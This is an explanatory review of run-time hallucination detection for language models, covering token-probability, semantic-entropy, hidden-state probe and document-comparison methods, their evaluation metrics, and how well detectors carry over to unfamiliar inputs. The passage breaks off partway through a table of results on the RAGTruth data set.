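# Whether run-time hallucination detection can flag risky outputs on previously unseen inputs

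## What a detector can do when there is nothing to check the answer against

Run-time hallucination detection automatically scores a language model's output for likely falsehood, during generation or just afterwards, before anyone relies on it. The detector has no correct answer to compare against, so it uses traces of the generation process, further answers to the same question or, where one exists, a document supplied with the question. A system can use the scores to warn its user about a doubtful passage or to withhold the passage. How far to trust the scores on inputs new to the detector is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as new.

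A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeated prediction. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and a sampling rule picks one. That token joins the text and the next step begins. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

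P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Nothing in this procedure checks facts, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the supplied source does not support. These are different faults. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define and measure hallucination, points out that a statement can be true but unsupported by the source document, or supported by a document that is wrong.

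Some of the best-documented examples come from court cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case of June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on case law fabricated by ChatGPT. The database held 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill.

In a laboratory test, researchers can compare an output with a reference (a correct answer or a trusted text), but a live question seldom comes with one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (2022) that finding a reference may be as hard as writing consistent text, and that a real-time system may have access only to the preceding words. A system can search for evidence, but this takes time. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues describe in *Real-Time Detection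 of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) checkers that split an answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. A single sentence may yield tens of claims, and each claim may need several searches and model calls.

### A score, a flag and a gate

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether they can legally withhold rent while the heating is broken, and the model answers, "Yes. In *Hartwell v. Osmond Properties* (1994), the court held that …" The legal principle may be roughly right, but the case does not exist.

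A token-level detector gives each token a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores where hallucination is more likely. For the case name "Hartwell v. Osmond", the scores might be 0.35 for "Hart", 0.62 for "well", 0.20 for "v.", 0.81 for "Os" and 0.77 for "mond". Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe how to turn these scores into marked text by choosing a threshold, keeping the tokens that score above it, and joining neighbouring ones into spans. A threshold of 0.5 marks "well" and "Osmond" but leaves "Hart" unmarked, which would look awkward to a reader. Obeso and colleagues instead give a whole name the score of its highest-scoring token, which here is 0.81.

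A flag leaves the answer in place and adds a warning. The interface might shade the case name, or pass a marker to another program that looks the case up. Once the score passes the threshold, a gate stops the generation, withholds the reply or replaces it, perhaps with a statement that the system has no reliable authority to cite. The same score of 0.81 can trigger either, but after a false flag the tenant wastes a few minutes checking a real case, while after a false gate the tenant gets no answer. A flag also has no effect unless the tenant heeds it.

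### The signals behind the score

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any signal, because the model already computes them. A detector can use the probability of the chosen token, or the entropy of all the candidates, H = −Σ p ln p, which measures how widely the probability is spread. If four surnames each have probability 0.25 at the point where the case name begins, the entropy is 1.39. If one has 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. Commercial interfaces commonly expose these probabilities, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), so operators can use this method without running the model themselves. It requires no extra generation and adds almost no delay. However, the probabilities alone don't indicate whether the candidates conflict in meaning. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs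 with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may split its probability between "big" and "small", or in the same proportions between "big" and "huge". Only the first split is a conflict of fact, and a detector that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish the two. Their detector therefore also uses the candidate words, but this does not solve the case of an invented surname with a probability of 0.97. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, argues that detectors built on a single signal fail when the model is confidently wrong.

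Measuring disagreement between sampled answers avoids the problem of wording. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with three steps. The system first asks the model the same question several times (ten in their main experiments). It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together when each logically implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups instead of over the words. If all ten answers name the same case, the result is 0. If they split over four cases in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 1.28. This simple version, which counts answers, needs only the model's text and so works on closed models; another version weights the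 groups by token probabilities. Both require extra generation and a comparison of meanings. The method targets only the hallucinations that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a rerun with a different random seed may change them. A model that names the same non-existent case all ten times therefore also scores 0.

Sampling can also produce scores for single tokens. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, drew three answers per question and flagged every position where the log-probability varied by more than a fixed amount. This flagged 72% of the tokens from a very small model and 27% of those from a larger one. Kumar did not report how many of the flagged tokens were false, so the result shows that small models are unstable but gives little evidence of how well the method detects hallucinations.

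At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property, here falsehood, from that list. Obeso and colleagues built a very simple one: p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state at a late layer of the network, w and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The probe runs in the same pass as the model, so each token's score is available as soon as the token is. But it needs hidden states and labelled examples, which are both hard to get. Goldshtein and colleagues note that frontier models do not provide their hidden states to outsiders. Some detectors avoid this problem by running the finished text through a separate open model, though Belikova and Rykov warn that this changes the signal and that studies should report it as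 a different method. To get labelled examples, Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model search the web and label each name, date and citation in thousands of answers as supported or not. When a human annotator independently labelled 50 of these items, the two agreed on 84%. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so the repeated sampling happens during training and not while a user waits.

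The model can also judge its own answer. The simplest method asks the model to state its confidence and needs only its text output. Another method, P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the "true" token as the score, so it requires access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version whose prompt also includes several sampled answers for comparison and up to 20 solved examples. Each method requires at least one more call to the model after the answer is complete.

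When the model answers from a supplied document, as in summarisation or retrieval-augmented generation (where a system first fetches documents for the model to use), a separate program can test whether the document implies each sentence of the answer. *CORTEX* (2026) instead measures how the hidden states at each answer token change when the document is present, on the assumption that groundless tokens respond differently. Entailment tests need only text, whereas CORTEX needs access to the model's internals, and both run after the answer has been written. A clean result from either shows only that the answer follows the document. These methods apply to the tenant's question only if the chatbot retrieved case law. Legal research tools hallucinate even with retrieval, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates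 of 17% to 33% in such tools.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, timed several of these signals on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, using one data-centre processor. The table lists the timings and the access each signal requires. Perplexity, in the top row, is a standard measure of how improbable the chosen tokens were.

| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra generations per answer | Seconds per 100 answers | When a score can exist |
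|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | Token probabilities | 0 | 4.5 | With each token |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states, labelled examples | 0 | 4.6 | With each token |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, very short | 10.9 | After the answer |
| True-or-false judgement | Token probabilities | 1 | 173.9 | After the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text of several samples | 5 | 443.8 | After all the samples |
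| Comparison with a document | A relevant document | Not measured | Not measured | Usually after the answer |

The absolute times would differ on other machines. Semantic entropy takes roughly a hundred times as long as the fastest methods, mostly because it has to generate five more answers. For a gate, the last column matters as much as the running time. A probe can stop the text at the word "Osmond", whereas a gate that relies on sampling has to hold back the entire reply until the other answers are finished.

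### Where the task came from

Most early work on detection, for example in summarisation and machine translation, compared an output with a reference and judged whole sentences or documents. In 2022 Liu and colleagues posed the task of finding individual false words without a reference, and published a data set for it called HaDes. They had first tried to label text from GPT-3, but annotators could not agree on what was false without an original to compare it with. So they took passages from English Wikipedia, hid some of the words, had an older language model, BERT, fill the gaps with different ones, and kept the most fluent of 20 altered versions. Human judges then compared the altered text with the original and decided whether each change counted as a hallucination. The judges reached consensus on 10,954 of the 12,719 items they labelled. Those items make up the data set, and 54.5% of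 them are hallucinations.

HaDes also tested detection in two settings. In the offline setting, the detector receives the complete text. In the online setting, it receives only the text before the word in question, as it would during generation. The best baseline detector labelled 72.8% of items correctly offline and 71.6% online, so withholding the later text reduced accuracy only slightly in that test.

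These figures are dated, since the detectors were small models of their time and the errors came from word substitution. Belikova and Rykov class HaDes as synthetic and caution that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to the errors that models make on their own. Newer data sets, including those of Min and colleagues and of Obeso and colleagues, label text that a model wrote in full. As with HaDes, "reference-free" still means only that the detector has no reference when it is used. The people who labelled the HaDes data had the reference, and somebody usually needs one to train a probe, set a threshold or find out whether a detector works.

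### The numbers that describe a detector

Imagine a detector that has scored 1,000 case citations, 100 of them invented, and has flagged every citation above some threshold.

| | Invented | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are hallucinations: 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations: 80 of 170, or 47%.

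Users see a detector's precision in how many of its flags are correct, and precision changes with the base rate of hallucinations even if the detector stays the same. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). If only 10 of the 1,000 citations were invented, the same recall and false positive rate would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of about 7%. A detector that looks useful on a test set with many hallucinations can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a model that hallucinates less.

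Changing the threshold changes every figure except the base rate. To avoid fixing one, most studies report the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that the detector scores a random wrong item above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, but a gate set at 0.5 would then let through every answer that had scored between 0.5 and 1. Halving the scores would also worsen calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are wrong. An operator therefore can't use a high AUC to decide where to put the threshold. The AUC also depends on the benchmark. Belikova and Rykov treat every reported score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, since the benchmark determines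 which errors occur and what counts as catching one.

### Two senses of "unseen", and three of "coverage"

Almost every published test uses inputs that the detector has not seen, but these inputs can be new in two ways. Suppose a developer trains a probe on one model's answers to questions about tenancy law. A later question about broken heating is new, but it comes from the same source as the training data. A question about drug interactions is a new kind of input, called out of distribution. So is a request to summarise a contract, or the original tenancy question put to a different model. The boundary is not sharp, and commercial leases could fall on either side, so a study has to state how far its test data lie from its training data.

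Detectors are usually tested only on new questions of a familiar kind. Li and colleagues, for instance, split each data set at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the test questions are new but come from the same source as the rest. To test a detector on a new kind of input, researchers train it on one data set and test it on another. Farquhar and colleagues did this with a simple probe and found that its performance deteriorated. They explain that a trained detector relies on future questions following the patterns it learned from past errors. Their main argument for semantic entropy is that it needs no such examples. But using the score in a gate still requires someone to choose a cut-off, normally from labelled answers to a particular set of questions. That cut-off can be wrong for a new kind of input even if the score still ranks the answers well.

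"Coverage" is also ambiguous, because the literature uses it for three unrelated quantities. Statistical coverage is the share of cases for which a guarantee holds, such as the error bound for a conformal threshold, a cut-off set from labelled examples. The answer rate is the share of questions that a gated system still answers. If a chatbot withholds its reply to 30 questions in 100, its answer rate is 70%, whether or not the 70 replies are right. Coverage can also mean the kinds of error that a detector can catch. A legal chatbot could answer 95% of its questions, stay within its error bound on invented citations, and still miss every real case it misdescribes, because its probe learned only to score names and dates.

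## Tests on familiar kinds of input

The fullest evidence that token-level detection works comes from the probe that Obeso and colleagues published in September 2025. They wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers as the model generated them. Most earlier tests had used quiz questions with short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong as a whole. A medical or legal answer of several paragraphs mixes true details with false ones, so a single verdict is of little use to the reader.

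### Training the probe

Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers. The answers tended to be vague, so they wrote LongFact++, which is ten times as large. A language model listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and wrote 20 questions on each. Another 500 prompts ask for biographies, about 1,000 ask for research summaries with references, and 500 ask for the facts of landmark American court cases. Obscure cases were unsuitable because the models mostly declined to answer. Every prompt ends by asking for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent something.

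Each model under test answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the names, places, dates, quantities and citations in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels counted as hallucinations. A real name in the wrong context also counted, because the instructions required each item to be correct in its sentence. Claude sometimes labelled a passage that the answer did not contain, so a program discarded every span it could not find word for word in the answer.

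The probe is the one-line classifier from the previous section, p = σ(w·h + b). It reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the network, which in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B means layer 76. Training it takes some care, because a labelled span is often longer than the error inside it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe that had to score every token of the phrase highly would learn to distrust the word "born". The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, therefore has two parts:

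L = (1 − ω) Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, highest pᵢ in span s)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a score p moves away from its label y (1 for a hallucination, 0 otherwise). The left-hand sum runs over all tokens and gives those inside a labelled span ten times the weight. The right-hand sum runs over spans and uses only the highest score in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the loss depends on every token at first and only on the spans by the end.

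Suppose the three tokens of a false date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average penalty per token is 1.34, because two of the scores are far from 1. The span penalty is only −ln 0.9 = 0.11, because it depends only on the highest score. If the date is correct and the scores are the same, the span penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, and training pushes the 0.9 down. The span penalty is therefore low when a wrong span has at least one high-scoring token, or when a correct span has none.

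A stronger variant uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe and leaves the original weights unchanged. The matrices and the probe train together, so the hidden states come to separate true from false more clearly. However, the matrices also change the model that writes the answers. With the settings used for the main results, the modified Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4.1, where 50% would be parity. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised the win rate to 52.8% and the MMLU score to 71.2%, and lowered detection AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890. Obeso and colleagues recommend the penalty in practice, though their main results come from probes trained without it.

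### Results on long answers

The main test used 2,000 prompts, half from LongFact and half from LongFact++, that were kept out of training but were similar in kind to the training prompts. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, on these prompts and on three other data sets. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags 10% of correct items.

| Test set | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, LoRA probe | Recall, semantic entropy | Recall, linear probe | Recall, LoRA probe |
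|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| LongFact++ (long answers) | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 29% | 70% | 78% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (quiz answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 40% | 69% | 65% |

On long answers, the probes perform much better than the other methods. Token probabilities matched semantic entropy on LongFact and beat it on LongFact++ and HealthBench, but their AUC never exceeded 0.74. Asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68. The probe also performed about equally well on people, dates, organisations and the other types of name, so its average is not due to one easy category.

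The size of the gap over semantic entropy is uncertain because the method was designed for sampled answers to a question, and Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it to single names inside a long text. They cut the answer just before the name, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. After a phrase such as "She also worked with", many names could be true, so wide variation there need not signal an error. The figure of 0.71 is for this adaptation, and a better one might narrow the gap.

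The evidence that probes detect more than token probabilities do comes mainly from long answers. On short answers, the advantage of a plain probe is less certain. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the token probabilities reached an AUC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92, although the LoRA probe beat both with 0.97. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that measures of output confidence beat probes on AUC in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. The paper's argument for probes is that any signal a probe finds is present before the model writes its first word, so a system could flag the question before answering it.

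The TriviaQA scores are also somewhat inflated. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This removed the questions that the model got right only some of the time, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

### Held-out subjects, other models and shorter answers

Neither HealthBench nor MATH was used in training, but they test different things. HealthBench contains medical questions from lay people and professionals, and the LoRA probe did as well on them as on LongFact. However, only the source of the questions was new. LongFact++ already covers medicine, and the model that wrote the answers and the annotator that labelled them stayed the same.

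MATH, a collection of mathematical problems, is a much larger change. The solutions seldom contain names, so each is scored by its highest token score and labelled by whether its final answer is right. The AUC of 0.88 suggests that a probe trained on invented names also responds to some broader sign of error. The evidence comes from 500 problems for each of two models, and on the smaller model semantic entropy (0.85) matched the linear probe. The MATH result shows that a probe can transfer to a new kind of input, but other researchers have found transfer close to chance, so it may not transfer to others.

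Probes worked almost as well on other models' answers as on their own model's. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and ran every probe on the answers of the other four, by passing the finished text through the probe's own model. AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of a probe run on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better throughout, and every probe did better on the answers of small models than on those of large ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states true facts that a smaller one cannot recognise. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did almost equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B. Reusing labelled answers in this way saves money, because labelling each one requires a strong model and many web searches. For the three models they studied in less depth, 2,000 labelled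 answers were enough to train LoRA probes with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90.

Answer length mattered more than the choice of model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on quiz answers had an AUC on long answers about 0.10 lower than a probe trained on long answers, and adding more quiz questions did not close the gap. Training on long answers and testing on quiz questions lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. A developer who wants to monitor long answers therefore needs labels for long answers, even though quiz answers are cheaper to label.

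### How far the labels can be trusted

All these figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, so they are only as reliable as those labels. The earlier human check found 84% agreement but covered only 50 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also did not test for errors that the annotator had missed.

To measure how often the annotator makes mistakes, Obeso and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversational answers, planted 904 factual errors in 100 of them and ran the annotator on the result. It found 729 of the planted errors (80.6%) but also marked 15.8% of the unaltered items as hallucinations. They warn that real answers may be harder to label, because facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to look up.

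These two kinds of mistake affect the results differently. The annotator correctly labelled every planted error that it picked out, so the missing fifth consists of errors that it never marked. The test scores only marked items and so leaves these errors out, which means that the 72% recall covers only the hallucinations that the annotator noticed. If it noticed 80.6% of them and the probe caught none of the others, the true recall would be 58%. The probe probably does catch some of the others. Its training helps, because it puts a low weight on unlabelled tokens and so penalises the probe only slightly for giving a high score to an error that the annotator overlooked.

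Wrongly labeling correct items as hallucinations can instead make a detector look worse than it is. If 200 of 1,000 marked items are really false, an annotator with the error rate above would label those 200 as hallucinations, along with 126 of the 800 true ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 200, so its recall measured against these labels would be 61% and its AUC about 0.81.

That is lower than the probe's 0.90. The difference may be because false items are more common than in this example, or because the labels on real answers are cleaner. But the same annotator labelled the training and test answers, so a probe can also score higher by learning the annotator's habits. If the annotator tends to mark obscure but true facts as unverifiable, a probe that gives obscure facts high scores will look accurate. Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised AUC by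 about 0.01, so the result does not depend on one annotator. However, the two models are closely related, and a larger set of human labels would be a better check.

### Stopping an answer, or repairing it

A high AUC matters to users only if acting on the scores helps. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a system that stopped the model and replied that it did not know as soon as any token scored above a threshold. They used the LoRA probes with the penalty that protects answer quality. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

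Multiplying those rates shows what the gate removed. The table gives the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, before and after.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 | 48% |
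| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 | 71% |

The gate removed between 80% and 87% of the wrong answers, but it also removed about half of the right ones, and more than half for Gemma and Qwen. Even with the gate, half of the answers that Llama-3.3-70B still gave were wrong. Some operators might accept this where a wrong answer does serious harm and withholding an answer does little, but a general assistant that withheld half of its correct answers would lose its users.

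Obeso and colleagues also conclude that "practical reliability remains insufficient for production deployment", citing the recall of about 70% on long text and the loss of correct answers. They add that their method looks for invented items and can miss a false relation between two real ones.

A system can also respond to a high score by asking the model to reconsider. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system at the interpretability company Goodfire, using LongFact++ prompts and the model Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the estimate passes a threshold, the model has to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. They also trained the model on this step, using further probes to reward good corrections.

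The probe that judges claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation. During generation, it had to use claim boundaries predicted by the other probe, on a model that training had since changed. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, its precision was 85% and its recall was 56%, so most of its flags were correct but it missed nearly half of the hallucinations. An AUC of 0.94 is compatible with many pairs of precision and recall, so these figures don't measure how much performance fell between validation and live text.

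The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations that the system caught and properly withdrew another 36%, together about a third of all the hallucinations it produced. The complete system still reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of that reduction, 35 percentage points came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model hallucinate less in what it wrote next. Repair seems to waste less than a gate that only refuses, although the 58% also reflects extra training and a choice among 32 candidate corrections each time. As in the other study, a language model with web search judged what was false.

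### TokenHD and errors of reasoning

In May 2026, Min and colleagues released TokenHD, a detector for faulty steps in mathematical solutions, such as wrong calculations or inferences that do not follow. It is a separate language model, built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that reads a finished answer and scores every token. It needs only text, so it can check a closed model's answers, but it cannot stop an answer halfway because it reads only finished ones.

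Other models produced its training labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four "critic" models quoted the passages they judged wrong. Only 64% of the quotations matched the solution exactly. One of the critics, OpenAI's o4-mini, then traced the quotations back to the original wording, which raised the figure to 98%. Each token's label is a weighted average of the critics' verdicts, between 0 and 1.

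Min and colleagues chose the weights that brought the weighted average closest to reference labels on a small validation set. o4-mini received a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 received 0.30, and the open model QwQ-32B received 0.09. The combined labels scored 78 out of 100 for agreement with labels from stronger models, compared with 60 for a plain average. After filtering, about 49,000 solutions remained for training. Because few tokens in a solution are wrong, the training gave the wrong ones extra weight.

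The test labels came from GPT-5 and o3. The main measure is token-level F1, which combines the precision P and recall R of the flagged tokens as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when P and R are both high. On wrong solutions from four sets of mathematical problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector scored between 64 and 69 out of 100. In correct solutions it left 96% to 99% of the tokens unflagged, although wrongly flagging even 1% of tokens can put several false marks in every long solution. The smallest version scored 61 to 65 on wrong solutions, higher than the 51 to 56 of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size.

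The critic o4-mini had a higher F1 than TokenHD on all four sets, but TokenHD had the higher AUC, at 0.87 to 0.90 compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for o4-mini. This is partly because o4-mini only marks a token or leaves it unmarked, and finer-grained scores tend to raise AUC. TokenHD also takes much less compute to run because it produces its scores without writing out any reasoning.

The detector did well on new subjects as long as GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and the task stayed close to mathematics. Its F1 scores were 64 to 66 on physics, graduate-level science and finance, but 49 and 41 on two benchmarks of program code. When Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote the answers, the score fell to 41 on mathematics and to 22 and 28 on code. Some of the difference between models may reflect how often each makes errors, because F1 depends on how common errors are. Adding training examples from a new source does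 not always help. Training on a mixture of mathematics and code from both models raised the code scores sharply (from 22 to 68 in one case), but raised the score on Gemini's mathematics only from 41 to 42.

People also checked these labels, but less strictly than in the study of invented names. With help from another language model, they rated the existing labels for accuracy and completeness instead of labelling the solutions independently. The average rating was 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code.

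Min and colleagues also tested whether the flags help a model fix its own mistakes. Over three attempts, GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when it was told only that they were wrong, 19.9% when TokenHD marked the errors, and 20.3% when it was given the reference marks. TokenHD's marks were nearly as useful as the reference marks, but the model still failed to correct most of its wrong solutions with either. The scores helped more in choosing between solutions. On problems that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong, using TokenHD's scores to pick one of ten new attempts gave the right answer 35% of the time, compared with 26% for a majority vote. At least one of the ten attempts was right in 56% of cases.

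### Why the scores cannot be ranked against each other

TokenHD and the LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B both reach an AUC of about 0.90, but this does not show that they are equally good, because the two tests used different items, errors and labellers. The LoRA figure is the chance that the probe scores an invented name or date above a genuine one. The TokenHD figure is the chance that it scores a faulty token above a sound one, calculated only from solutions that contain an error.

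In their October 2026 study, *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by where the errors come from, which types of error the labels distinguish, and what unit of text receives a label. Two scores are comparable only if the benchmarks are compatible on all three, and also in their metric and how they convert a detector's output into the required unit. The LongFact++ answers are probably "semi-natural" by the study's definitions, because the errors are the model's own but the prompts encourage them. Error rates from such data will overstate what an ordinary user sees.

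The scoring unit alone can change a result completely. Suppose a model invents the case "Hartwell v. Osmond Properties" and a detector marks only the word "Osmond". The detector scores 0 if it must match the exact span. If the metric counts characters, precision is perfect but recall is 6 characters out of 29, for an F1 of 0.34. If marking any part of the invented name is enough, the score is 1. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 as the labels change from characters to words, names and sentences.

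People also disagree about span boundaries. Belikova and Rykov used 154 texts, each annotated by several people, and scored one annotator's marks as predictions against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 at the character level and 0.29 for exact spans. The exact-span F1 fell to 0.07 when the reference was everything that any other annotator had marked. A detector with a character-level F1 of 0.65 on these texts would therefore be about as good as a person, even though its score is well below 1.00.

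The researchers also propose a metric that gives full credit for any mark inside the reference span, so a detector isn't penalized for marking "Osmond" instead of the full case name. But a detector could also get a perfect score by marking a single character in each wrong passage, which would cover only 3% of the text in those passages. They therefore recommend reporting the metric together with a measure of overlap.

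Detection scores on the LongFact++ labels depend heavily on whether the detector judges single names or whole answers. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used the labels to judge whole answers, counting an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked items lacked support. By that rule, 67% of the test answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 45% of those from Llama-3.3-70B were hallucinated. The best detector had an AUC of 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.74 on the larger, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for the LoRA probes on single names. A classifier trained to predict semantic entropy did no better than guessing on the smaller model (AUC 0.49).

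The two studies used different detectors and different amounts of training data, so the unit being judged does not account for the whole drop. But an answer of about 740 tokens (the median length here) can contain dozens of names, and judging them all together is a different task from judging each one. On short quiz answers, Fujikawa and Sato's same method had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94.

A detector can also have a high AUC when many of its flags are wrong. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small multi-layer network on the released LongFact++ labels. They report an AUC of 0.95 with a precision of 89% on LongFact, and an AUC of 0.92 with a precision of 39% on TriviaQA. However, their AUC figures deserve little weight because they equal the accuracy to four decimal places in every row of the results, which is unlikely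 to happen by chance with two different measures.

### The age and size of the models

Obeso and colleagues published probes for five models released between June 2024 and January 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. All but one have 24 billion parameters or fewer. TokenHD was trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost model from July 2024, and Gemma-3-12B dates from March 2025. By late 2026 most of these models are about two years old, and all are much weaker than the leading systems.

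It is hard to predict how the results would change with a current model. Llama-3.3-70B was slightly easier to monitor with its own probe than Llama-3.1-8B was. But precision falls when a model invents less. With a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 10%, three in four flags are correct if 30% of names and dates are false, but only about one in four if 5% are. The errors that remain in a stronger model may also differ in kind from those the probes learned to recognise. None of these studies ran a hidden-state probe on a leading commercial model, which outside researchers could not do without the developer's help.

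## Tests on new data sets and new subjects

Obeso and colleagues' probe kept most of its accuracy on medical questions and mathematical problems it had never trained on. Other groups have seen much larger losses when testing detectors on new data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that none of the detectors they tested did better than guessing outside its training data. They also showed that part of the detectors' success on familiar data had little to do with hallucination.

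### How a detector can score well by recognising the task

Dubanowska and colleagues tested mainly on RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked each passage that the document did not support. The answers come from three tasks: answering everyday questions, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record (data-to-text). The models hallucinate much more on data-to-text than on the other two, so the researchers tried a rule that ignores what the answer says and flags all data-to-text answers and no others. On answers from Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP, then the best published detector for this data set, estimates from the model's internals how much an answer relies on the document and how much on memory. This far more elaborate method had an AUC of 0.73 or 0.75, depending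 on the version.

The published figures imply the following counts for the 450 test answers.

| Task | Hallucinated | Supported | Total | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | 150 | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | 150 | 0.58 |
| All three together | 226 | 224 | 450 | 0.73 |

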